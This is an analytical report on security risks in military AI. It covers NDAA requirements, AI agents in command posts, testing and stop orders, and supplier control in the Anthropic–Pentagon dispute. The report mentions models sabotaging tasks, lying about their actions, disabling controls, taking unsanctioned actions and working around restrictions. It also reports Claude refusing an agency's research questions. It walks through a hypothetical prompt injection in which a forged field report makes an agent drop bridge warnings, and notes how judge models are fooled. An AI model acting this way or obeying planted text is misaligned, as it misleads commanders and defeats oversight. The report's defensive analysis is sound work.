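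The person with the signing key is an obvious target for bribery or threats. Two-person approval requires each new version to be signed by two people who hold separate keys. If one engineer in a thousand would sabotage a model, and the two act independently, the chance that both would is one in a million. That calculation no longer holds if one commander can order both of them to sign. At least one of the two should therefore answer to somebody outside that commander's control, and so should auditors.

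A Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 applies some of this to software that programmers write with AI. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets they used, and that a person must review and approve AI-generated changes to functions critical for security or safety. The instruction treats all AI-generated code as unverified. However, it concerns AI that writes programs, and the report doesn't mention a second approver or the signing of models that recognise targets.

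When prevention fails, an army can return to an earlier version of the model. Suppose it released new versions in January, April and June, and discovers in September that someone poisoned the data in March. The April and June versions are both suspect, so it has to go back to January's and lose five months of improvements, possibly including the ability to recognise a vehicle that the enemy introduced in May. If nobody can date the poisoning, the army can't tell which version is safe. The older version also has to be in storage, run on the current equipment and carry a signature that the drones still accept. As with a quarantined application in NGC2, the false entries that the poisoned model has already made stay on the map until somebody corrects them.

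### What the 2026 defence act requires

Congress addressed several of these concerns in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the defence secretary 180 days to issue a security policy for all the department's AI. The policy must cover threats including model tampering, attacks through suppliers and prompt injection, and set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) adds a security framework to address insider threats, data poisoning and tampering, which the department must then impose on its contractors. The framework covers training data, model weights and the software used to evaluate models, so as written, it would apply to someone who tampers with the tests.

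| Section | Requirement | Due | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1512 | Department-wide AI security policy | 16 June 2026 | No sign that the department issued it |
| 1512 | Report to Congress on current AI security and its gaps | 31 August 2026 | No sign that Congress received it |
| 1513 | Security framework and rules for contractors | No date for the framework; progress update by 16 June 2026 | The certification programme it should build on is paused |
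| 1515 | AI threats added to cybersecurity training | December 2026 | Unclear |
| 1533 | Team to assess AI models; common method; assessment of major systems | June 2026; June 2027; January 2028 | The last two dates are still ahead |
| 1535 | Committee on advanced AI, with a report to Congress | April 2026; January 2027 | No sign by 30 June 2026 that it existed |

The blanks in the last column are weak evidence of failure, because the reports go to congressional committees and the act doesn't require the department to publish them. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, give the same caveat about the committee on advanced AI. The department also already has a guide to AI security risks, which the September instruction directs programmers to follow.

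The delay to the contractor rules is better documented. Section 1513 requires the department to build them, as far as it can, on existing programmes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, a scheme for checking that contractors protect government information. On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the scheme's second phase, which was to start in November, and began a review to make it less burdensome, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. The department's chief information officer says contractors must still protect the information in the meantime. Such rules take time even without a pause. *CMMC for AI?*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that the certification scheme began with the act for 2020 and took years to complete.

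Congress left the department room to put speed first, because Section 1513 requires it to weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI down. Basumallik and colleagues contrast this with a January memo in which the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared that "speed wins", and they expect the department to favour speed. The January strategy also called for adopting new commercial models within 30 days of their release, according to War on the Rocks. That leaves little time to look for a backdoor, especially if the supplier does not hand over the model's weights.

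Checking models for hidden behaviour also requires staff. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer leads the assessment team under section 1533. In October 2026 GAO, the auditors who had reviewed NGC2, reported that this officer's division for responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts as of February and was unlikely to fill the rest (Military Times, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, 2026). The alternative would be the Pentagon's office for operational testing, but Hegseth cut its staff roughly in half in May 2025. War on the Rocks concludes that no part of the Pentagon has enough capacity to test generative AI independently, and that the department relies on the suppliers' own test results.

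GAO also asked officials on ten AI projects, some of them for identifying targets, about their plans. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after they entered service, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). This may be because some of the projects were at an early stage. But a backdoor that every test before delivery misses can be detected only in use, and only if somebody compares the model's answers with what was really there.

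The assessments due by January 2028 will also leave some systems out, because *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) requires them only for "major" systems, which must have at least 500 users a year. Maven easily has enough users. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems may be open to only a few people. A planning tool that a leader reserved for a dozen trusted aides, as in the coup scenario, would have far too few users to qualify.

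## AI agents in the command post: planted instructions and orders to stop

An attacker needs access to a model's training data or finished file to plant a backdoor in it, but may be able to manipulate an AI agent just by writing something that the agent will later process. The possible harm depends on what the agent is allowed to do on its own, and much of what the US military has announced for its agents is still only planned.

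### Plans, and agents already in service

On 9 January, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, issued an AI strategy that set up seven fast-moving projects. One of them, Agent Network, is meant to develop agents for everything from planning a campaign to carrying out the "kill chain", the steps between finding a target and striking it. Each project had six months to produce a first demonstration.

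The Pentagon announced the launch of Agent Network in late June. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, its agents continuously search intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds, but do not select or strike targets on their own. Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra, provide the technology, and the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America are partners. The release calls this AI "at operational scale", but it describes most of the benefits in the future tense and says testing will continue "throughout development and fielding", so the launch probably marks the start of a programme rather than the delivery of a finished tool.

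Six weeks earlier, the Pentagon's AI chief had told Congress that more than 60,000 agents were already in service, all deployed through GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial AI models (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). His examples were agents that search the US legal code and answer questions about the law of armed conflict. He said his office was still developing agents for the work of European Command's headquarters.

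Army Cyber Command uses AI agents to help analyse networks. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October that a person still supervises all of the agents' work. His staff review daily and weekly which tasks the agents could do without a check.

Supervision gets harder as the number of agents grows. In Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), a defence intelligence security official who does not work on Agent Network called tracking every agent's performance a major challenge and governing all of them nearly impossible.

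### A field report that contains an instruction

In a hypothetical example, a brigade plans to cross a river by the northern bridge at noon. Overnight, 400 reports arrive from patrols, drone crews, local officials and social media, and an AI agent summarises them for the commander's morning briefing. The agent can also search the reports, save notes for the next shift and send requests to the supply system. Six of the reports mention enemy engineers near the bridge.

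The enemy has sent one of the other reports, about a flooded road, under a local official's name. At the end of it, the enemy has written that the six bridge reports are out of date and that any software summarising the reports should leave them out. The agent leaves them out, so the commander's summary doesn't mention engineers at the bridge.

This is prompt injection, and the enemy did it without breaking into a computer or changing the model. Because the agent can also send supply requests, the same method could have sent fuel to the wrong place. A false note saved for the next shift would outlast the report that caused it, and other agents might pick it up. Richard and colleagues, in an August 2026 paper on testing agents in command and control, point to demonstrated attacks in which one language model passes a planted instruction to another.

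The attack works because a language model receives the operator's instructions, the 400 reports and the agent's own notes as one long sequence of tokens, and calculates each new token from all of them. Markers show where a report begins, and training teaches the model to give the operator's words more weight, but an unusual or well-phrased report can outweigh this learned tendency. Well-written database software, by contrast, receives commands and data separately, so it can store a sentence in a "remarks" field without ever treating it as a command.

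Telling the agent to ignore every instruction in a report would not solve the problem. A patrol may write "disregard my 0200 report, I misread the map", and a good summary has to take that into account. The forged lines have much the same form. The agent should act on them only if the sender has the authority to withdraw other people's reports, which the wording alone can't establish. Richard and colleagues add that a format check does not show that incoming material is safe, since a perfectly formatted report can still change what the agent does.

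Better training makes the attack fail more often, but an enemy can keep trying. If an agent ignored 999 out of 1,000 planted instructions on average, and each attempt were independent, an enemy who sent 1,000 would have a 63 per cent chance that at least one worked. The failed attempts would also leave roughly 1,000 strange reports, which somebody could find if they looked.

A human check of the summary may not catch the omission either. An officer who reads 20 of the 400 reports at random has about a 27 per cent chance of seeing any of the six about the bridge, and must then notice that the summary leaves the bridge out. A simple word search that lists every report mentioning the bridge would be a better check, and an independent one, because the search program cannot follow instructions in the text.

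The safest control on the agent's actions sits outside the model. If the supply system rejects every request from the agent that an officer has not confirmed, it doesn't matter what text caused the request. This rule can't protect the summary, because the agent needs no special permission to leave out six reports. An agent that only reads reports and writes summaries is therefore less dangerous than one with many tools, but it can still mislead a commander.

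No prompt injection attack on a military command agent appears to have been made public. The bridge case shows how such an attack could work but doesn't indicate how often it would succeed.

### Why a passed test may prove little

The Pentagon has promised rigorous testing of Agent Network. Richard and colleagues examined what such tests could establish. They reviewed 26 documents, mainly from the United States, Britain and NATO, extracted 240 testing practices, and interviewed about a dozen specialists. A test provides evidence of how a system behaves under test conditions. Whoever approves the system for service also needs an argument that it will behave the same way in the field. Richard and colleagues found that agents weaken this argument even when the tests are sound.

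Ordinary testing assumes specifiability, meaning that testers can describe in advance what the system will receive and do. Nobody can test every case, so testers group similar cases and try one from each group. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, an agent proposes to reassign two units. It would move a maintenance unit to a different area, and it would pull away the unit protecting the main attack an hour before the attack begins. Both are "reassign a unit", so a tester might try only the harmless one. The agent also chooses its own sources while it works, so no test plan can list everything it will read, including a forged report about a flooded road.

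Stability is the assumption that the system in service is still the one that passed the test. An agent works in many steps, and each depends on the one before. An agent that got each of 50 steps right 99 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would complete only about 60 per cent of its tasks without a mistake. Real errors are not independent, so this calculation is too simple. Two headquarters could also give the same agent the same problem and receive different plans, though neither had done anything wrong.

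An agent's memory makes its behaviour even harder to keep stable. In the paper's example of a group of warships, the agent passes its own guesses to the next watch along with real observations, and the incoming officer cannot tell which is which. The agent's behaviour may have changed since it was tested, but its version number has not, so existing rules do not require a new test. Its priorities can also shift, and an observer may be unable to tell whether it is responding sensibly to new intelligence or has misunderstood what the commander wanted.

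Composability means that parts that work separately also work together. An agent might have three subagents, or further agents, separately write the supply, strike and reconnaissance plans. Each plan could be sound on its own but assume a different timetable, and the fault would appear only when the main agent combined them. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker who combined two models obtained unsafe output 43 per cent of the time, although each model alone complied less than 3 per cent of the time. Because the attacker chose that combination deliberately, we can infer little from the figure about a typical command system. But the experiment does show that a combination of models can be unsafe even when each model scores well on safety.

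Supervisability is the assumption that a person can understand what the system is doing and intervene in time. If an agent proposes 200 changes an hour, one officer has 18 seconds to review each. A very high approval rate might mean the proposals are excellent, or the officer has stopped checking them. The paper recommends recording which proposals officers reject and why.

The paper has least to offer on supervisability. It does not assess methods for proving that supervision works, because these require experiments with people, which its review did not cover. Yet the announcement of Agent Network relies heavily on human judgement, with commanders "in charge of every decision". Until somebody measures how well commanders catch an agent's mistakes, that promise shows only that a person is present, not that the supervision works.

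### Smaller claims, with an expiry date

Richard and colleagues propose claims narrow enough to test. "This agent is safe for planning" is too broad, but testers can check "This agent summarises reports for a brigade, using these three tools, and an officer confirms every supply request." They would examine the agent's whole path, including the sources it consulted and the tools it used, because an acceptable final answer can hide a dangerous step. They would also run the same task many times to learn how much the results normally vary, because without that baseline nobody can tell whether a strange plan is a sign of change or ordinary variation.

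Testing would continue after the agent enters service. One method is to keep a frozen copy of the approved system, with its original memory, and give it a sample of the reports the working agent receives. If their answers increasingly differ, the working agent has probably changed. This works well for detecting gradual drift but is much less useful against prompt injection, because the frozen copy might also obey the forged report and leave out the bridge.

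Checking so many paths by hand is laborious, so developers increasingly use another language model as a judge, but the judge can also be fooled. In one study the paper cites, researchers altered an agent's written reasoning without changing its actions, which raised the judge's false positive rate by up to 90 per cent. The paper concludes that such judges are better suited to finding cases for people to examine than to approving a system.

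Adding a new agent would reopen the approval of the whole group, and each approval would state the conditions under which it expires and name an owner for the remaining risk. This would be hard to reconcile with the January strategy's 30-day deadline for adopting new commercial models. The strategy also created a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by law. Depending on its members, the board could use that power to speed up pointless paperwork or to remove useful tests.

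The paper infers the difficulties from how agents and tests work, not from testing a command system. Many of the methods it recommends come from recent preprints, and nobody has tried them in military command.

### Why an order to stop may miss part of the system

Suppose the brigade staff discover the forged report at 10:00 and order the agent to stop. By then it has assigned a subagent to move fuel trucks to the bridge. The screen shows that the agent has stopped, but the subagent keeps sending orders to the trucks. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article from October 2026, describes a similar invented case, in which a delegated agent continues to redirect military shipments through a separate service.

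This can happen without malice or even a fault in the model. The stop button ends the main agent's program, but the subagent may be a separate program on another server, with its own access key that works until it expires or somebody cancels it. Requests already waiting in the supply system can be processed with no agent running. Another agent may have copied the false note about the bridge and begun its own work from it. Richard and colleagues report that current systems often struggle to pass a correction to every subagent and later session, and that damage accumulates until the last copy has received it.

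*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) describes control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. The brigade's staff sensed the problem and decided correctly, but their intervention reached only part of the system. The confirmation on the screen then impaired their sensing too, by giving them a reason to stop looking.

To prove that the order to stop worked, the staff first need to revoke the permissions of the main agent and of everything it delegated to. The supply system itself has to reject their requests, as the Delta server rejects a tablet whose key an administrator has cancelled, because asking the agents to stop is not enough. Designers can make this easier by giving subagents keys that expire after ten minutes unless the main system renews them, but a broken radio link may then also stop an agent that is working properly.

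Proof also requires a record that the agents cannot alter. An agent's statement that it has stopped is weak evidence, because the agent may lack information about some delegated tasks. Eurasia Review recommends records from the systems that grant permissions, carry out actions and register the effects. For the fuel trucks, that means checking the supply system's log for orders issued after 10:00. Someone should also radio a driver to ask where he is going.

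Finally, an order to stop has to take effect before a deadline. Suppose the trucks will reach the last turning before the bridge at 10:30, and the staff start work at 10:00. They need five minutes to decide, four to cancel the keys and six to check the log and call the drivers, so they finish at 10:15. But if nine servers accept the cancellation in four minutes and a tenth, on a bad connection, takes 40, the trucks still reach the bridge, even though the average delay is under eight minutes. A test should therefore report the worst delay as well as the average. People have to set limits beforehand on any weapon that acts faster than they can.

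Stopping an agent halfway through a task can cause harm, for example by leaving half of a brigade's fuel on the wrong side of a river. Richard and colleagues propose a design that records each agent's actions so that software can reverse them. The software could cancel a booking, but it couldn't recover fuel that trucks had already burned.

Staff will also hesitate to stop an agent if they can't do its work themselves. Eurasia Review therefore recommends that operators practise essential tasks without AI. Under the January strategy, however, exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review, which gives commanders a reason to include it. An exercise could satisfy both by starting with the agents and switching them off halfway through.

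Proof that agents had stopped would be hardest to get for a tool that the US Army is seeking to attack enemy networks. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026), which relays documents obtained by The Intercept, describes agents that would copy themselves onto nearby devices, erase themselves afterwards and report back as little as possible. According to the project page, they must work "with minimal human oversight". They would stay quiet because any transmission could reveal the attack, but an operator who wanted to call them back would then have little evidence that every copy had stopped. The most useful logs would be on the enemy's computers. It is not known whether a working version exists. A built-in expiry time might limit the danger, though the operator could not easily confirm that it had worked either.

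### When the agent itself is the insider

An agent might also exceed its authority when nobody has planted an instruction and every order has arrived, because the model is misaligned, meaning it pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that armed forces should treat this risk as they treat the risk from their own staff.

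The argument for treating AI models as potential insider threats has two parts. First, insiders have authorised access, and AI models now have it too, including on the Pentagon's classified networks. Second, an insider threat involves harm to national security. The official US definition covers harm done "wittingly or unwittingly", so it does not depend on whether a model has intentions. In research settings, models have sabotaged tasks, secretly obtained tools that were off limits, lied about their actions and tried to disable the controls on them. However, most insider programmes define an insider as a person, so they may not cover a model with the same access.

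Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing each model in the setting where it will work, monitoring it continuously, blocking harmful actions, and setting rules in advance for revoking its access. These measures would also help against prompt injection, because a monitor can block a forbidden supply request whether a forged report or the model's own aims caused it.

The case is weakest where it applies laboratory results to the command post. Researchers often design such tests to provoke bad behaviour, and Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that models won't necessarily behave this way in service. Results from 2026 make the concern harder to dismiss. The UK AI Security Institute saw agents take unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, according to Eurasia Review. The same article says Anthropic reported that its models had worked around restrictions to reach protected data and submitted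 a sensitive form on a real website. Several of Anthropic's cases came from regular use rather than tests, but the company described the consequences as minimal. None of this involved a military command system, and an agent that tries too hard to finish its task is very different from one that plots against its users.

The memo goes too far when it calls the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. A security service can test a model in the same situation a thousand times, which it can't do with an officer. But officers differ from one another, while thousands of agents may run on copies of one model. If that model misbehaves in a certain situation, all the agents may do so on the same day.

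The January strategy addresses the trade-off in one sentence: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That may be right for an agent that looks up laws, but for one that moves fuel or ranks targets, it depends on how quickly people can take away its access and carry on without it. Withdrawing a model stops every agent that runs on it, whereas the rest of a headquarters can keep working when one officer is suspended.

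## Suppliers that can cut off or alter a system: Starlink, Microsoft and Anthropic

The brigade staff had trouble reaching every part of their agent when they wanted to stop it, but the company that supplied the model might be able to stop all of it at once, from another continent, while the brigade still needs it. A supplier can keep up to three powers over a system after delivery: to end the service, to change the software, and to see or access the customer's system.

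A supplier may cut off or alter a system for its own reasons or because a government orders it to. An employee, or an intruder who has broken into the company, may also misuse this power. A promise from the supplier covers only some of these cases, so a military customer also needs to know what the supplier is technically able to do, which depends mostly on where the system runs.

### Where the system runs

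| Where it runs | Ending the service | Changing the software | Seeing or reaching the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the supplier's own network, such as Starlink | The supplier can do it at once | The supplier can do it without asking | The supplier can see at least which devices connect, and roughly where |
| In a cloud that the supplier maintains, such as Microsoft's | The supplier can do it | The supplier usually can, through routine updates | Its engineers often can, because they repair faults |
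| On the customer's closed network, such as a local copy of an AI model | The supplier can only refuse new versions and support, unless the software needs a licence renewed | The customer has to install the change | The customer has to let the supplier's staff in |

Starlink terminals connect to satellites operated by the American company SpaceX. A soldier's terminal works only if the network accepts it, and SpaceX can block a single terminal by its identity or every terminal in an area.

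Blocking an area is risky near a moving front. Suppose an operator draws the boundary along Monday's front line to keep the enemy from using the service. If a brigade advances eight kilometres past it on Tuesday, its drone crews lose their video during the advance. A list of approved terminals avoids this problem, because an approved terminal works wherever its owner takes it. But it also shuts out terminals that soldiers bought privately and never registered, and a captured terminal keeps working until somebody reports it. Such a list might explain why the Russian troops who lost Starlink looked for Ukrainian helpers, who could have registered terminals in their own names.

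A fault in the operator's software can disconnect a crew's terminal just as a deliberate cut would, possibly along with every other unit's. Spare terminals don't help, because they depend on the same operator. The crew needs a link from a different operator, or one of the radio and wire fallbacks described in a later section.

### Repairs by people who may not log in

The access that a cloud supplier such as Microsoft has to a system matters as much as its power to end the service. Clouds need constant repair, and the engineer who understands a fault may live abroad and have no security clearance. Repairs often require access to the control plane, the layer administrators use to manage the cloud, which intruders reportedly reached in the Air Force's Cloud One.

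Such an engineer can help through a digital escort, a person with a clearance who enters the commands the engineer proposes, so the engineer never logs in. This keeps the uncleared engineer from browsing the system, but it protects against harmful commands only if the escort can recognise them.

If a military supply database stops accepting entries, the engineer might send a 300-line script in which 299 lines repair the database and one gives an outside account permission to read it. Repairs often change permissions, so that line would look ordinary. The escort would have to notice it while users wait, and probably knows less about the database than the engineer, who would otherwise not have been needed. A clearance shows that the authorities trust the escort, but not that the escort can read the script.

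A second engineer, chosen by the customer and skilled enough to have written the repair script, would be a much better check. The customer can also run the script on a copy of the database first, or let escorts enter only commands from an approved list. These precautions slow repairs, and an approved list is least useful for an unfamiliar fault. Excluding foreign engineers is not enough, since somebody can bribe or threaten a citizen too.

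### An AI model that disappeared in three days

An AI model that customers use over the internet is as easy to cut off as a satellite link. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control order that effectively forced it to switch off two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They had been public for three days, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*.

The government made this decision, so even a customer who trusted Anthropic completely would have lost the models. The case concerned commercial products, not a command system, but an allied army that had built its planning tools on one of those products would have had to replace it over a weekend.

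By then, Anthropic was in court with another part of the same government over a different version of Claude, which runs on the Pentagon's closed networks. That dispute was at first about what the military may use Claude for, and later about whether Anthropic could sabotage Claude.

### The two limits

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the company was the first developer of the most advanced AI models to put them on US classified networks. The Pentagon granted the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in 2025 the two sides signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), its main argument to the federal appeals court in Washington, gives the company's side of what followed.

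Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. The company says the Pentagon accepted these terms at first. In September 2025, during negotiations over adding Claude to GenAI.mil, officials asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic offered to relax its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where an error could kill American troops or civilians, and that the law did not yet account for what AI can learn from huge amounts of data about people.

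In January, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post that draws on the appeals court's opinion. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave him three days to accept the wording. By Anthropic's account, Hegseth threatened either to label the company a supply-chain risk or to take Claude under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry. It is hard to see how both threats could be justified, since the label would treat Claude as a danger to the military while using the Act would imply that the military needs it.

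Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth ordered the designation, which he signed on 3 March. The designation bars Anthropic's products from the department's systems and from the work contractors do for the department. On 6 March the department's chief information officer gave everyone up to 180 days to remove the products.

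The government had a serious argument for controlling military technology itself. *Anthropic and the DoW*, a commentary on the dispute, quotes Jeremy Lewin, an undersecretary of state, who held that elected leaders must have exclusive control of technology embedded in the armed forces. He pointed out that a company can change its terms and that people can disagree about what the terms mean. An officer planning a lawful operation has good reason not to want a supplier's lawyers involved. The concern had some basis in experience. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, the government told the court that Anthropic had once objected that an operation under consideration would violate its terms.

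Anthropic's position is also reasonable. A company that knows its product makes mistakes may decline to sell it for uses where those mistakes kill people. The Pentagon was free to buy from another supplier, and Anthropic says Amodei offered to help with an orderly handover. The journalist Timothy B. Lee replied to Lewin that the Pentagon could simply not renew the contract. Hegseth's designation went much further, because it also affects other companies that use Claude in their work for the department.

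None of this shows what Anthropic could do to a copy of Claude that the Pentagon already had. Lewin said the military could not trust a system that a private company "can switch off at any moment". Whether Anthropic could do that is a technical question that can be checked separately.

### Could Anthropic switch off or alter Claude?

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, made the technical case in a memo that the government disclosed during the lawsuit. The memo quotations here are ones Anthropic chose for its brief. Michael wrote that Anthropic was seeking "an operational veto" over military operations. He called it a "hostile party" that could "disable its technology" or "surreptitiously alter" Claude before or during a battle. In a later statement to the court, he described ways the company could influence its models before and after delivery. One concern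 was that some Anthropic engineers have clearances and may get access to a model in service.

Anthropic replied that it has "no back door or remote kill switch". The company says that once Claude is on a closed government network, company staff cannot log in, see how anyone uses the model, check whether users obey Anthropic's terms, or install changes that the department has not approved. Its engineers can get access only with the department's permission and under the department's supervision.

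Anthropic has much the stronger case on whether it could switch Claude off remotely. It cannot send commands to a model on a network without an outside connection. The government eventually abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude after deployment, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. This concession is better evidence than Anthropic's own assurances because the government was Anthropic's opponent and had good reason to keep the claim. Palantir gives a similar assurance about Maven, but no such concession supports it.

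Claude reaches military users through other companies' platforms, and those companies may have powers that Anthropic lacks. Anthropic calls a deployed model "static", which is true of the model file, but an agent that runs on it can still change its behaviour as its memory fills up. Richard and colleagues warned of this in agents generally.

The government has a stronger case about what Anthropic does before delivery. Anthropic's training influences which requests the model will refuse, and this behavior remains in the delivered file. Claude could refuse to help an officer on a closed network plan a strike, even though nobody at Anthropic knew about the request or acted to stop it. Anthropic's brief correctly describes its usage policy as "just a contractual limitation", but that description does not apply to what the model learned in training. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon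 Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the appeals court noted the company's own admission that it "encodes restrictions into Claude".

There is some evidence of such refusals. According to Steptoe, the government showed that Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds that Anthropic later resolved the problems the court cited. Amodei had told the Pentagon that he knew of no case in which the company's restrictions had obstructed a military operation. Both accounts can be true, since the refusals Steptoe describes affected research. But a refusal that takes the supplier several days to fix could get people killed in a battle, which is what the department said it feared.

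Anthropic's control over later versions depends on who installs them. The court gave weight to the possibility that the company could supply updates. If the department has to approve and install each one, Anthropic can offer an altered version or withhold an improved one, but it can't force a change on the department, whose old copy keeps working.

These powers fall well short of sabotage. Anthropic argues that a real saboteur would have accepted the Pentagon's terms and quietly subverted the system instead of arguing in public. This is a good reply to the claim that the company's refusal revealed hostile intent, because a supplier who agrees to everything is just as able to hide a backdoor in its model, like the hidden behaviour described earlier. However, the reply doesn't address the less dramatic worry that an honest company's openly stated limits might influence how its model behaves.

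The "all lawful uses" clause would have given the department a right to demand that Anthropic remove refusals from the model, but it would not have removed any itself. The government told the California court that it would have taken none of the disputed steps if Anthropic had accepted the clause. So the designation resulted from the contract dispute, not from the discovery of a dangerous function in the software.

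Anthropic also points out that the Pentagon ordered it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, and that Michael was still negotiating after the designation. On 4 March, the day the formal notice arrived, he wrote to Amodei, "I think we are very close here". That makes it hard to believe he thought he was dealing with a saboteur. The six-month order is weaker evidence, because a force can distrust a supplier and still need time to replace it when switching the system off immediately could do more harm than keeping it. But a department that could accept the risk for six months could probably have given the company the 30 days that the law normally allows for a reply.

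### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* compares them. Section 3252, which applies only to defence, covers the risk that an "adversary" compromises a national security system. Section 4713, part of a 2018 law on government purchasing, covers the risk that "any person" sabotages or otherwise manipulates a product.

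On 27 August the federal district court in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on section 3252. It found that the designation was invalid and that the government had unconstitutionally punished the company for its public statements. It permanently barred the government from enforcing the designation.

On 25 September the appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon on section 4713, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the law concerns "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The court saw no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered necessary. It also found that the Pentagon had adequately shown that no milder measure was available. The Pentagon had not followed the required procedure before the designation, but the court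 held that this had not affected the outcome.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that section 4713 also requires malicious intent, according to Steptoe. The word "sabotage" gives her some support, since it usually means deliberate harm. The majority relied on the broader phrase "otherwise manipulate", which could cover almost any supplier that decides what its product will and won't do. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the government could now use the law against other American companies whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs.

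The judges asked whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and where the law was ambiguous they deferred to the government because national security was involved. They did not have to decide whether Claude was likely to fail in a battle, or whether it was riskier than a competitor's model. At the hearing in May, Katsas had worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao had called it "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Both descriptions are fair, but they apply to every supplier's large language models.

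The section 4713 designation remains in force as of early December 2026, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it. The ruling does not ban Claude from the rest of the government. Anthropic asked the full appeals court for a rehearing on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court does not appear to have answered yet. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

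Two days after the government's filing, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. When asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude, he replied "Not for sort of war activities", which does not rule out other uses. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a web post that quotes the interview, also cites CNBC's report that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed.

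Michael complained in the interview that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are much broader than the two limits in the company's brief. He may have been describing its standard terms, which Anthropic says it had offered to relax, or the two sides may still disagree about what the offer covered.

### Keeping a copy

A locally held copy is the strongest protection against a sudden cut-off. If a force has the model's file, enough computers to run it, and a licence that doesn't expire, the model will keep working even if the supplier goes bankrupt or falls out with the government. A local copy also prevents the supplier from watching the customer's requests, provided the network is closed.

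Such a copy still contains any refusals or backdoors that were in the file on delivery. After a year without new versions, it may also perform worse than the enemy's model and contain flaws that the supplier has since fixed for other customers. Suppliers may be unwilling to hand over their most valuable files, because each extra copy increases the risk of theft. A local copy is impossible for some services, such as Starlink, which depends on the supplier's satellites.

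### Several suppliers

A second supplier helps against a cut-off, an unwanted update and a model that refuses a task, as long as the force can switch in time. The Pentagon's removal order allowed 180 days, which gives a rough idea of how long switching takes. If a supplier gives 30 days' notice and replacing it takes 180, the force goes without the system for five months. To switch, staff have to rewrite their instructions for the new model, connect it to their databases and repeat the tests. They can do most of this in advance if they run both models regularly, but then they pay for two systems.

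The Pentagon has eight approved suppliers of advanced AI, but this protects it less if several of them run in the same company's cloud, because one failure there would stop them all. All eight are also subject to US law. That may be an advantage for the US military, but eight American suppliers protect an ally from an American export order no better than one does. An ally would need at least one model that it can run at home, even if that model is weaker.

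### Contracts

A contract can require the supplier to give a year's notice before withdrawing, help with the handover and deposit a copy of the system with a third party, which releases it to the customer if the supplier withdraws. It can also limit what the supplier may do with its access. Anthropic says it proposed language that expressly gave up any veto over operations. The Pentagon could have accepted that language and still insisted on its own clause about lawful uses.

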